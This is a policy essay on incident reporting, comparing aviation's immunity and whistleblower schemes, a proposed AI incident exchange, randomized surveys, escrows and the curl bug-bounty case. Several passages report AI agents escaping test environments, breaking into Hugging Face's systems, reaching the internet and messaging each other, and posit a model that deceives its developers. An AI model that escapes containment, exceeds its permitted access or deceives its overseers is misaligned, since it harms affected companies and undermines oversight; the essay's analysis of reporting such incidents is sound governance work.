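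A report filed to gain immunity can still contain a real warning. Immunity is useful only to someone who may have broken a rule, so it gives nobody a reason to invent an event. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, recalls clipping the corner of restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He heard that he was cleared to enter when the controller had told him to remain clear. His report gave him limited immunity and gave NASA an example of a confusing phrase that could mislead other pilots.

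Immunity probably skews which incidents people report more than it reduces the accuracy of their reports. It gives people a reason to report rule-breaking that someone else might have noticed, but no added reason to report hazards that broke no rule. According to AIN, altitude deviations, which controllers can see on radar, were still the most common subject of charter companies' ASAP reports in 2025. This may be due to immunity or simply because such deviations are common, and we can't tell which from the figures.

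NASA can handle the reports that pilots file as insurance against penalties because it only has to read them. A body that investigated every report would need a far larger staff. The five-year condition also discourages pilots from relying on these reports for protection. Pilots may file as often as they like, but once the FAA has found a violation, another within five years can bring a penalty even if the pilot reports it promptly.

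### Error counts at Dallas–Fort Worth

Protecting the person who made a mistake does not help if somebody else controls how the mistake is recorded. Between November 2005 and July 2007, managers at the radar facility that guides traffic around Dallas–Fort Worth disguised 62 errors and lesser lapses by their controllers, recording 39 as pilots' mistakes and 23 as "non-events". The DOT Office of Inspector General investigated whistleblowers' allegations in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008). The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles such disclosures, concluded that the managers wanted to record fewer controller errors. According to The Washington Times (2008), the FAA found that about 25% of the facility's reports misclassified errors, compared with 3% nationally.

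It was the second such finding in three years. An earlier inquiry had found that the facility had failed for seven years to investigate suspected errors properly. The managers responded by carrying out the investigations but misclassifying the results. Requiring an investigation achieves little if the investigator has a stake in the result. AIN's *FAA plans changes for error reporting* (2008) reports that the FAA removed the manager and the assistant manager and sped up the installation of software at Dallas. The software automatically detects when aircraft come too close to one another, so the error count no longer depends entirely on people who could be embarrassed by it.

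In the same year, the FAA began introducing a non-punitive programme for controllers, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. Recorded controller errors then rose by 53%, from 1,234 in the 2009 financial year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed the rise mainly to greater willingness to report. The inspector general doubted this because errors had also risen by 39% at the centres that handle long-distance traffic, where software had detected them for years. Some of the national increase may therefore have reflected worse safety, but the auditors could not determine how much.

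A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. When charter companies' ASAP reports declined in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation listed better safety, better compliance and the time of year as possible reasons, but cautioned that employees might have stopped taking part. An AI regulator that introduces a safe harbour should expect the same difficulty, since reports may double because companies have become more honest or because their models have become more dangerous.

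### Hidden illness and unused warnings

Aviation's immunity covers a pilot's mistakes but not a condition that makes the pilot unfit to fly. Pilots need a medical certificate, and an ASAP committee that learns of a medical problem has to tell the FAA's regional flight surgeon immediately, so many pilots avoid creating any record of a problem. William Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots and found that 56% had ever avoided health care for fear of losing their certificate. About 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. The sample was not random, and the survey covered health in general, but mental illness is a likely reason for concealment. In an anonymous survey of airline pilots published in 2016, about 13% of those who answered the mental-health questions met the threshold for depression.

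In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden his mental illness from his employer deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators thought he had probably feared losing his right to fly, and with it his income. Immunity from a fine would not have addressed either fear. An AI company may be in a similar position if it discovers that its best model deceives its developers. The fine for failing to report might be $1 million, but the company would worry more that customers or regulators would stop it from selling the model.

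Aviation officials also received warnings that they did not use. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In its preliminary report, the National Transportation Safety Board counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Voluntary reports and FAA data going back to 2011 indicated that helicopters triggered at least one cockpit collision alert a month. The FAA restricted the helicopter route only after the crash.

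The 2009 audit of ASAP had also criticised the FAA for not using inspectors' quarterly summaries to look for national trends. Inspectors sent headquarters a summary for each airline, which typically gave the number of reports but not their nature. This was partly because the airlines were concerned about protecting their data. Confidentiality also kept the auditors from checking the airlines' records to see how often committees had accepted accidents into the programme. A receiver that promises secrecy therefore needs permission to combine reports and search them for patterns, and someone with authority over the hazard must be responsible for responding.

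### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The AI agents that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026 prompted an attempt to build something like ASRS for AI. On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. The foundation, which supports open-source software, hosts the discussion.

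Members would report any incident in which an AI system enters another organisation's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Under this rule, a member would have to report an incident even if its agent had mistaken a real company for a simulation.

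The draft resembles the NASA system less than its supporters suggest. Axios and the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive report its main terms, which differ from NASA's as follows.

| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Member organisations |
| Who receives | A public agency that cannot punish | An exchange with independent governance; governments may observe but not control it |
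| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for immunity | 72 hours to tell customers of a credible data exposure; four business days to tell SAFE |
| Publication | Reports without names | A preliminary public report within 30 days, where appropriate |
| Follow-up | None from the reporter | An update on repairs within 90 days |
| Legal protection | Relief from fines and suspensions | None |

SAFE would thus ask more of a reporter than NASA does and give less in return. Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, whose data experts can study after an accident. That is a good way to find causes, but it is accident investigation, whereas ASRS excludes accidents and does not check what pilots write. A plaintiff's lawyer would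 also want such detailed technical evidence, and SAFE could not keep it out of court by promising confidentiality. A National Academies review of airport incident reporting notes that an organisation can protect reporters only as far as the law allows.

The alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing information. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice-president, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But much of what security teams share concerns attacks by outsiders, and admitting that one's own agent attacked somebody else is more embarrassing and more likely to lead to a lawsuit. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's agents carried out, would clearly have been reportable under the draft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined the alliance when the draft came out.

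Accascina mainly criticizes SAFE for having no equivalent of NASA, a public body without a commercial interest in the outcome. He would have public institutions such as the OECD help define incidents and distribute lessons, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. He also proposes keeping reports confidential while making lessons public by default. Exceptions would be narrow and temporary, and the company involved could not decide them alone, so that it could not treat damage to its reputation as a security risk.

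SAFE was still a proposal in early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a request for comments. Later that month, OpenAI introduced its own reporting framework and disclosed six more incidents, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026). A company that writes its own framework also decides which failures the framework covers.

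### Should AI companies get immunity?

A pilot's decision to report depends partly on the chance that the FAA will find out anyway. Justin Philip Flores, replying to Accascina on CircleID, points out that controllers can see aircraft without a pilot's report, but no outsider can see what happens inside an AI laboratory. Flores gives the example of ROME, an agent that escaped its limits at Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected the activity, but the researchers at first took it for an ordinary security incident and eventually described it as an anecdote in a much longer paper. A company that can avoid punishment by keeping quiet gains nothing from a promise of leniency. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists. That would help companies that already want to share incidents, but it would not give reluctant companies a reason to report theirs.

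A stronger reply is that governments can make hidden incidents easier to discover, as the FAA did with its software at Dallas. The rules GovAI recommends on preserving data and tracing agents would do this. Immunity and surveillance work better together than either does alone. For example, if the rules raised the chance of discovery from 1% to 20%, immunity from a $1 million fine would be worth $200,000 to a company instead of $10,000.

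Anonymity is harder to transfer from aviation to AI. Hundreds of thousands of people hold American pilot's licences, so a report about a misheard instruction could have come from almost any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If a report described an unreleased model breaking into a model host, most readers in the industry could guess the company. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Combining several companies' reports, as they suggest, would hide which company had a routine failure, but readers could probably still identify the company behind a spectacular one.

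The word "inadvertent" is also harder to apply to a company's mistakes than to a pilot's. A pilot may mishear a radio call, but a company decides over months how much to spend on containing its models. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, but one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet in May, and testing resumed after a related incident in July. Pilots are also on board the aircraft, so they have a reason to be careful even with immunity.

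Aviation already treats companies differently. If an employee's ASAP report reveals that the airline itself broke a rule, the FAA can handle the airline's violation under a separate disclosure programme. The airline can avoid enforcement only if it discloses the violation and promptly acts to prevent a repeat. An AI regulator could offer the same terms and withdraw them from a company that keeps reporting the same failure.

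The most serious objection is that immunity could excuse negligence. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for its other proposals. Suppose spending 5 on better containment would cut a developer's chance of a serious accident from 10% to 2%, and victims could sue for 200. The spending avoids 0.08 × 200 = 16 in expected damages, more than it costs. If a prompt report cut the damages by 80%, to 40, the spending would avoid only 0.08 × 40 = 3.2, and the developer would do better to skip the containment and report any accident afterwards.

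A narrower protection avoids most of this problem. The law could stop victims and regulators from using the report as evidence but let them prove their case by other means. If they could still prove 60% of cases, better containment would avoid 9.6 in expected damages and would remain worthwhile. Congress wrote such a rule for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Courts may not admit a company's report to the government, or documents it created solely to prepare one, but plaintiffs can still seek the underlying logs. A safe harbour could also exclude accidents, as ASRS does, and protect only reports of near misses. It would then not cover the Hugging Face breach, because the agents broke into a real company's systems.

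Another option is to protect individuals and leave the company fully liable. The National Academies review describes a "just culture" as one that holds people to account for reckless or deliberate acts without unduly punishing them for honest errors. An engineer who misconfigured a test environment could report the mistake and be protected, while the company would remain liable for skimping on containment. But a government has few penalties to waive, because AI engineers do not need a licence. They mainly fear their employer, so the employer would have to agree not to punish them, as airlines do under ASAP, or the law would have to forbid such punishment. A company that remains fully liable also has a strong incentive to discourage its engineers from sending these reports outside the company.

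Because the evidence from aviation transfers imperfectly to AI, GovAI's suggestion of a pilot scheme makes more sense than a permanent exemption. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a deposit that developers recover in stages if they take part in good faith. A pilot could combine this protection with the deposit for a limited class of events, such as escapes from a test environment that harm nobody, and require the company to report within days and preserve its logs.

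To test whether the trial had worked, inspectors could look for escapes in a random sample of each company's logs from before and during the trial, and calculate what share of those escapes the company had reported. If that share did not rise, the companies would have received immunity for reports they would have made anyway. The number of reports would be a poor test, as the FAA discovered with its controllers.

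## Protecting employees who report their employer

An AI company can dismiss an engineer who reports a problem and cancel shares that make up much of the engineer's pay. Lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have tried to limit that power. Economists have also tested ways of hiding who complained, which work much better in a large factory than in a team of ten.

### What an AI employee can lose

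AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Employees who lose their jobs usually lose any shares that have not vested. In 2024 OpenAI's exit terms put even vested shares at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

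After the press covered the story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements still kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

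The new terms did not affect OpenAI's power to fire people. In early January 2026 the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, who had told colleagues that she opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The technology news site Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. It also reported that Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false".

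Similar disputes followed. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that in October, three more people whom OpenAI had fired said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

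Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may have a good reason to fire someone who also raised an alarm, but a company that wants to retaliate will look for a legitimate reason to cite. Allegations about confidential information are especially hard to judge, because an employee may need to copy or share internal documents to show that a danger is real, and the company may call this a breach of contract and sue. Coworkers can't easily tell who is right either, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the difficulty of proving retaliation discourages those who stay from reporting.

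An employee who reports their employer may struggle to find another job, since only a few companies train the most advanced models and a bad reference can reach all of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of California's AI law, adds that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in the industry, so the employee may also worry about a partner's career.

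The expected loss from retaliation can be very large. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) cites earlier research that found retaliation rates of between 6% and 38%. An employee who has $2 million in unvested shares and sees a 20% risk of dismissal expects to lose $400,000 by reporting. If a court would restore everything in half of such cases, the expected loss is still $200,000, not counting legal fees and years of waiting. This loss belongs in k, the cost of filing, so the employee will stay silent unless they value reporting a real incident at more than $200,000.

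### Whom the law protects

Before SB 53, California already barred employers from retaliating against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 created more violations to report. According to LawAI, any employee can now tell the authorities that a frontier developer failed to report a critical safety incident, or that a large frontier developer broke its published safety framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

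A smaller group of "covered employees" may also report dangers even when no law has been broken. They are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the group could include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Read literally, the law protects these reports only if the danger is a single incident above its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

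Suppose an OpenAI employee had told California's Attorney General in May 2026 that the company's agents were reaching the internet from inside a test. State officials later decided that even the Hugging Face breach in July was not reportable, so OpenAI's silence in May probably violated no reporting rule. To be protected, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the silence did violate a rule, or that the agents threatened a catastrophe. The law protects reasonable mistakes, but few people would want to risk their career on a judge finding their mistake reasonable.

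AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, but SB 53 protects contractors only if they can persuade a court that they are really employees. The law also does not explicitly protect people who go to the press, even when danger is imminent. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

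The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A fine of $10,000 is negligible to a large developer, which by definition has annual revenue above $500 million. If firing a witness raised the developer's chance of avoiding a $1 million fine by two percentage points, the expected saving would be $20,000, twice the maximum fine for retaliating.

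A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent. The employee can seek damages and a court order. Once they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. That rule could decide a case in which the employer gives an unrelated reason for the dismissal.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send each reporter monthly updates, and brief the board every quarter on what employees have disclosed. The updates could reassure people who doubt that anyone will act on their report. But the company can more easily guess who wrote a report when fewer employees may use the channel, and LawAI notes that nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify them. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who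 reports an honest hunch may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them. The channel also won't help the many AI insiders who don't know their employer has one or don't trust it.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would protect more reports. It would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

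Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists the bill as still in committee in early June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Neither version had become law by late August.

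| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Employees, but only some of them for dangers that break no law | Employees, plus contractors in the defence-bill version | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others, including relatives who could suffer retaliation at work |
| What they may report | Violations of law and catastrophic risks | Violations, security vulnerabilities and substantial, specific dangers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
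| Remedies | Damages, court orders and a fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement and double back pay | Remedies and penalties under national law |

*Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) found that European and American whistleblower laws differ considerably in both protection and rewards. The EU's 2019 directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers more people than California's law and protects some who go public, for example when the authorities did not respond in time or the danger is imminent. Its main gap is that whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has broken the law or is about to, so it may not cover reports of a dangerous but lawful experiment. An engineer in San Francisco who reported to EU authorities would also probably depend on American courts to reverse a dismissal.

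### Does protection produce false claims?

Employers object that a worker who expects to be fired for poor performance could report something, true or not, to become harder to fire. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested this in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg with 600 participants, nearly all students.

In each of 30 rounds, the software put people into random groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a rule and gain 50 points at the bystander's expense. The employee knew whether the employer had done so and could make a true or false report. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and could pay for an investigation that revealed the truth. Finally, the employer could fire the employee unless the employee had protection. Half the employees were less productive than the replacement the employer could hire, so they could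 expect to be fired even if they kept quiet.

Some participants played without any protection. Others played under one of two rules: either any report protected the employee from dismissal, or a report did so only if an investigation confirmed it. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the study, calls the first rule "belief-based" protection and the second "fact-based" protection.

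| | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees reporting real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees reporting real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees reporting when nothing had happened | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees reporting when nothing had happened | 14% | 38% | 5% |
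| Prosecutors investigating after a report | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Misconduct by employers of less productive employees | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Misconduct by employers of more productive employees | 42% | 56% | 46% |

Protecting everyone who reported brought in more true reports and many more false ones. The precision of the reports fell from 71% to 58%. A prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a true report and lost 20 by investigating a false one, so investigating paid only if at least two-thirds of reports were true. Protection pushed precision below that level, prosecutors investigated less often, and employers broke the rule no less than before. (The rise from 42% to 56% was not statistically significant.)

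Protecting employees only when their reports were confirmed eliminated most false reports and kept nearly all true ones. Employers with less productive employees broke the rule about half as often under this policy as when any report brought protection, but the study could not establish that they broke it less often than with no protection at all.

Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the fact-based rule as policy, because real investigations take time and make mistakes. They cite a German nurse who correctly reported misconduct at work but lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour. When they changed the game so that investigations missed 30% of misconduct, employers broke the rule more often, at rates of 32% and 65%. A fact-based rule would work poorly for AI incidents. OpenAI needed nearly two months to connect its agents' odd behaviour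 in May with a serious breach, and an employee who had reported the behaviour in May would have had no protection in the meantime.

The experiment also makes belief-based protection look worse than it probably is. In the game, protected employees could not lose their jobs for any reason, false reports carried no penalty, and nobody had to offer evidence. In California, a company can still dismiss a poor performer if it proves it would have done so without the report, and employees need reasonable cause for their belief. A lawmaker could keep the reasonable-cause standard, deny protection to people who knowingly lie, and let employers rely on performance records that predate the report.

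Statistics from real cases do not show how common false claims are. The US Department of Labor's whistleblower programme dismissed 56% of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but those cases were about retaliation, and an employee can fail to prove retaliation even if the original warning was true.

### Hiding reporters behind random answers

An employee who complains about a manager can be identified even if nobody leaks their name. If a company investigates managers only after complaints, a manager under investigation can infer that somebody complained, and in a small team may guess who. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyse how a manager can exploit this by threatening to retaliate after any investigation. An organisation that responds too predictably to complaints may therefore stop receiving them.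 The remedy is to make investigations depend less closely on complaints, for instance by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained.

A staff survey can use the same idea. Suppose it asks whether employees have seen an incident that the company did not report. Before anyone sees the answers, software changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes", and leaves every "yes" alone. If 10% of employees answer "yes", the recorded rate will be 10% + (20% × 90%) = 28%. An analyst who sees only the 28% can work backwards:

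true rate = (recorded rate − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = 8/80 = 10%.

A manager who saw the answers could not be sure that any given "yes" was genuine, because the software produced 18 of every 28. But a recorded "yes" still raises the probability that the employee complained from 10% to 36%. Changing half of the "no" answers to "yes" would lower the 36% to 18% but make the estimate of the true rate less precise.

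Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this method at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about their supervisors' behaviour over the past year. Some workers answered directly. Others first heard that the software would record at least one in every five responses as "yes", so nobody who said "yes" would be the only one. The increases below exclude the answers the software changed.

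| | Reported when asked directly | Increase with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

Friendly conversation beforehand and leaving out questions about the worker's team had no clear effect. Explaining the method might have made workers more trusting in general, so the interviewers asked everyone another sensitive question without changing any answers. Both groups answered it alike, which suggests workers understood which questions the method protected. Nobody could check individual complaints, so some of the extra ones may have been false, but a worker had little to gain by inventing one.

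Older versions of the technique ask respondents to roll a die and say "yes" on certain numbers. People often say "no" anyway, which removes the protection for those who have something to report. Having software change the answers avoids this, but only if employees trust whoever runs it, so an outside body would probably do better than an AI company surveying its own staff.

The method needs many respondents. At an AI developer with 2,000 respondents, a recorded rate of 28% would imply a true rate of 10%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. In a safety team of ten where nobody had seen anything, the software would produce three or more "yes" answers 32% of the time. A regulator could use such a survey to find out whether unreported incidents are common at a company, but not whether a particular team has one. A "yes" also contains no details, and the details an investigator needs, such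 as the model, the date and the logs, may reveal who supplied them.

Random inspections work better for small teams. Suppose a regulator inspects a developer after every tip, and also in 30% of the quarters when it receives none. If tips arrive in 5% of quarters, only about 15% of inspections follow a tip, so managers can infer little from an inspection about whether they have an informant. With five developers, this would require about one and a half extra inspections a quarter. The inspectors would also have to avoid going straight to the file that the informant described.

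### Holding a complaint until a second one arrives

An escrow helps people who would speak up if they knew they were not alone. An employee leaves a dated complaint with a third party, which keeps it sealed until another person makes the same complaint and then releases both. Nobody has to be the first to come forward, and an employer will find two accounts harder to dismiss than one. *Information Escrows* (2012), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, sets out the idea.

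An escrow depends on having enough witnesses. If 20 other witnesses each have a 20% chance of filing, there is a 99% chance that at least one will file a complaint matching the first. With two other witnesses, the chance is 36%, so the first complaint will probably stay sealed.

Boudreau and colleagues doubt that escrow would have helped much in the Bangladeshi factories. They estimate that only 8% of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had a second, compared with 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. They conclude that a rule requiring several complainants would miss most cases. However, the survey covered only about seven workers per team, and the teams averaged about 53. If 7.7% of workers had suffered sexual harassment, as the survey implies, an average team would include about four victims. An escrow open to the whole team might therefore have found more matches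 than the survey did, but an AI safety team of seven people would not have those additional potential witnesses.

Waiting for a second complaint can also distort the decision to report. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models potential victims deciding whether to accuse someone who faces a heavy punishment if convicted. Each is more willing to accuse if others will too, so an accusation depends on guesses about other people as well as on what happened. In the extreme, accusations convey almost no information. One remedy the paper proposes is a lighter punishment. An escrow makes a wrong guess less harmful, because an unmatched complaint stays sealed, but it can't stop two colleagues with a grudge from agreeing to file together.

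AI incidents are also harder to match than complaints about a named harasser. One engineer might report that agents are leaving messages for each other, and another might report that the test environment has a route to the internet. Both could be describing the same failure, as they would have been at OpenAI in May, but a system that matched names or keywords would miss the connection. The third party would need a technically skilled person to read the sealed complaints, and employees would have to trust that person.

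Delay is the most serious drawback of an escrow, because the regulator can't act on a sealed complaint while a dangerous test continues. An escrow for AI staff should let the employee set a date after which the complaint goes to the regulator even if no one else has filed a matching one, or send it at once if the danger is urgent. In either case, the employee would be reporting alone and would need the legal protection that an escrow is meant to make less important.

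## Paying for reports

Outside researchers risk less than employees do when they report a flaw, but few will spend weeks examining someone else's product unpaid. Bounties give them a reason to do so. Software companies have paid bounties for security flaws since the early 2000s, and some AI developers now pay for ways around their models' safeguards. Experience so far suggests that it is easy to find people who want the money but hard to get them to check their work before they send it.

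### Who pays for a wrong report

A company that runs a bounty programme publishes a list of the products covered and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. When someone submits a suspected flaw, the company's staff try to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, new and within the rules, the company pays according to how serious it is. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to receive reports and handle payments. Google paid $17 million in bounties in 2025, and its largest single payment, in 2022, was $605,000, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

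The company pays hunters for results, regardless of hours worked. But its staff also have to check the reports that turn out to be wrong, and hunters face no penalty for submitting them. Someone who submits ten guesses and gets one right earns as much as someone who submits only the right one.

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models bug hunters who divide their time between finding suspected flaws and checking them, and who submit everything their checks have not ruled out. In this model, checking takes time and removes only reports that would have earned nothing, so hunters earn the most by not checking at all, whatever the size of the bounty.

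In the paper's numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 to the company, every report costs 1 to process, and one suspected flaw in five is real. The best bounty for the company is then 2.07. At that price, it receives four invalid reports for each valid one, and processing the invalid ones uses up about 58% of what it would otherwise gain. Real programmes received many invalid reports long before AI could write them. Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes invalid between 2013 and mid-2015, and HackerOne put its own invalid share at 54% before it tightened its rules.

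*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) points out that most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, which gives researchers an incentive to submit early. If a researcher has found a real flaw worth $500, and each day there is a 10% chance that a rival reports it, two days of careful checking cut the expected reward to $405.

### The curl programme

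curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the project's experience with security reports on a blog, in posts such as *The pressure* (2026).

The bounty programme began on HackerOne in April 2019 and offered from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Over nearly seven years it produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, an average of at least $1,150 per flaw. In the early years more than 15% of reports were real, and the bad ones were usually easy to spot.

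By the end of 2023, the programme had received a few reports written by AI chatbots. Its decline began slowly in the second half of 2024 and accelerated in 2025, when such reports multiplied and fewer than 5% of all reports were real. The AI-written reports also took longer to reject because they looked professional. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that included a demonstration and fake output from a debugging tool. The supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl.

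Stenberg (2025) explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took hours or days and usually involved several of the seven people on the security team. If each invalid report took five hours of work (an invented figure), a fall in the valid share from 15% to 5% would raise the time wasted per real flaw from 28 hours to 95. The bounty would then be a small part of the total cost of each real flaw, including staff time.

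Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on payment. He added a question to the form asking whether reporters had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public ridicule helped a little. Bans failed because a banned user could open another account the next day. HackerOne's reputation scores, which fall when a project rejects a report, did not keep bad reports out either, since a person hoping for one lucky payment has little reason to protect an account or a reputation.

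On 26 January 2026 Stenberg announced that the payments would stop at the end of the month. He rejected suggestions to charge for each report instead, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

### What happened when the money stopped

On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Later that month the flood had "dried out substantially", but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, and Stenberg could not tell which change was responsible. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that after the return, reports came faster than ever and most were good.

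In his weekly emails, Stenberg counted a report every 20 hours in April 2026 (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*) and about ten a day that October (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*).

| Period | Did curl pay? | Reports | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to end of 2023 | Yes | Fewer than 2 a week | 15% confirmed |
| September 2025 | Yes | 3–4 a week | Under 5% confirmed in 2025 |
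| Mid-April 2026 | No | About 8 a week | Mostly good |
| A week in October 2026 | No | About 10 a day | Mostly accurate, but often trivial |

Curl received better reports after it stopped paying for them, but the case does not show how much ending payments contributed. AI tools for finding flaws improved greatly in the same months, so the reports would probably have got better even if curl had kept paying. The project also changed platforms twice in five weeks. A fair test would stop payments at a random selection of similar projects and continue them at the rest.

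Money may also not have been the reason for the bad reports. HackerOne's data showed that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, received no more reports than before, while curl's numbers rose sharply. At Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member said that a project that had never paid a bounty had seen a 600% increase. AI had cut the effort of filing almost to zero, so under the threshold formula even a small reward, such as public credit for finding a flaw in famous software, could make a doubtful report worthwhile.

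While curl's reports were improving, submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts paid programmes, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, according to Computing. Most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bounty in April until it could filter reports better. Both cases fit the view that paying for reports attracts poor ones. However, HackerOne, which also hosts paid programmes, said it was seeing more high-quality reports that bug hunters had produced with AI.

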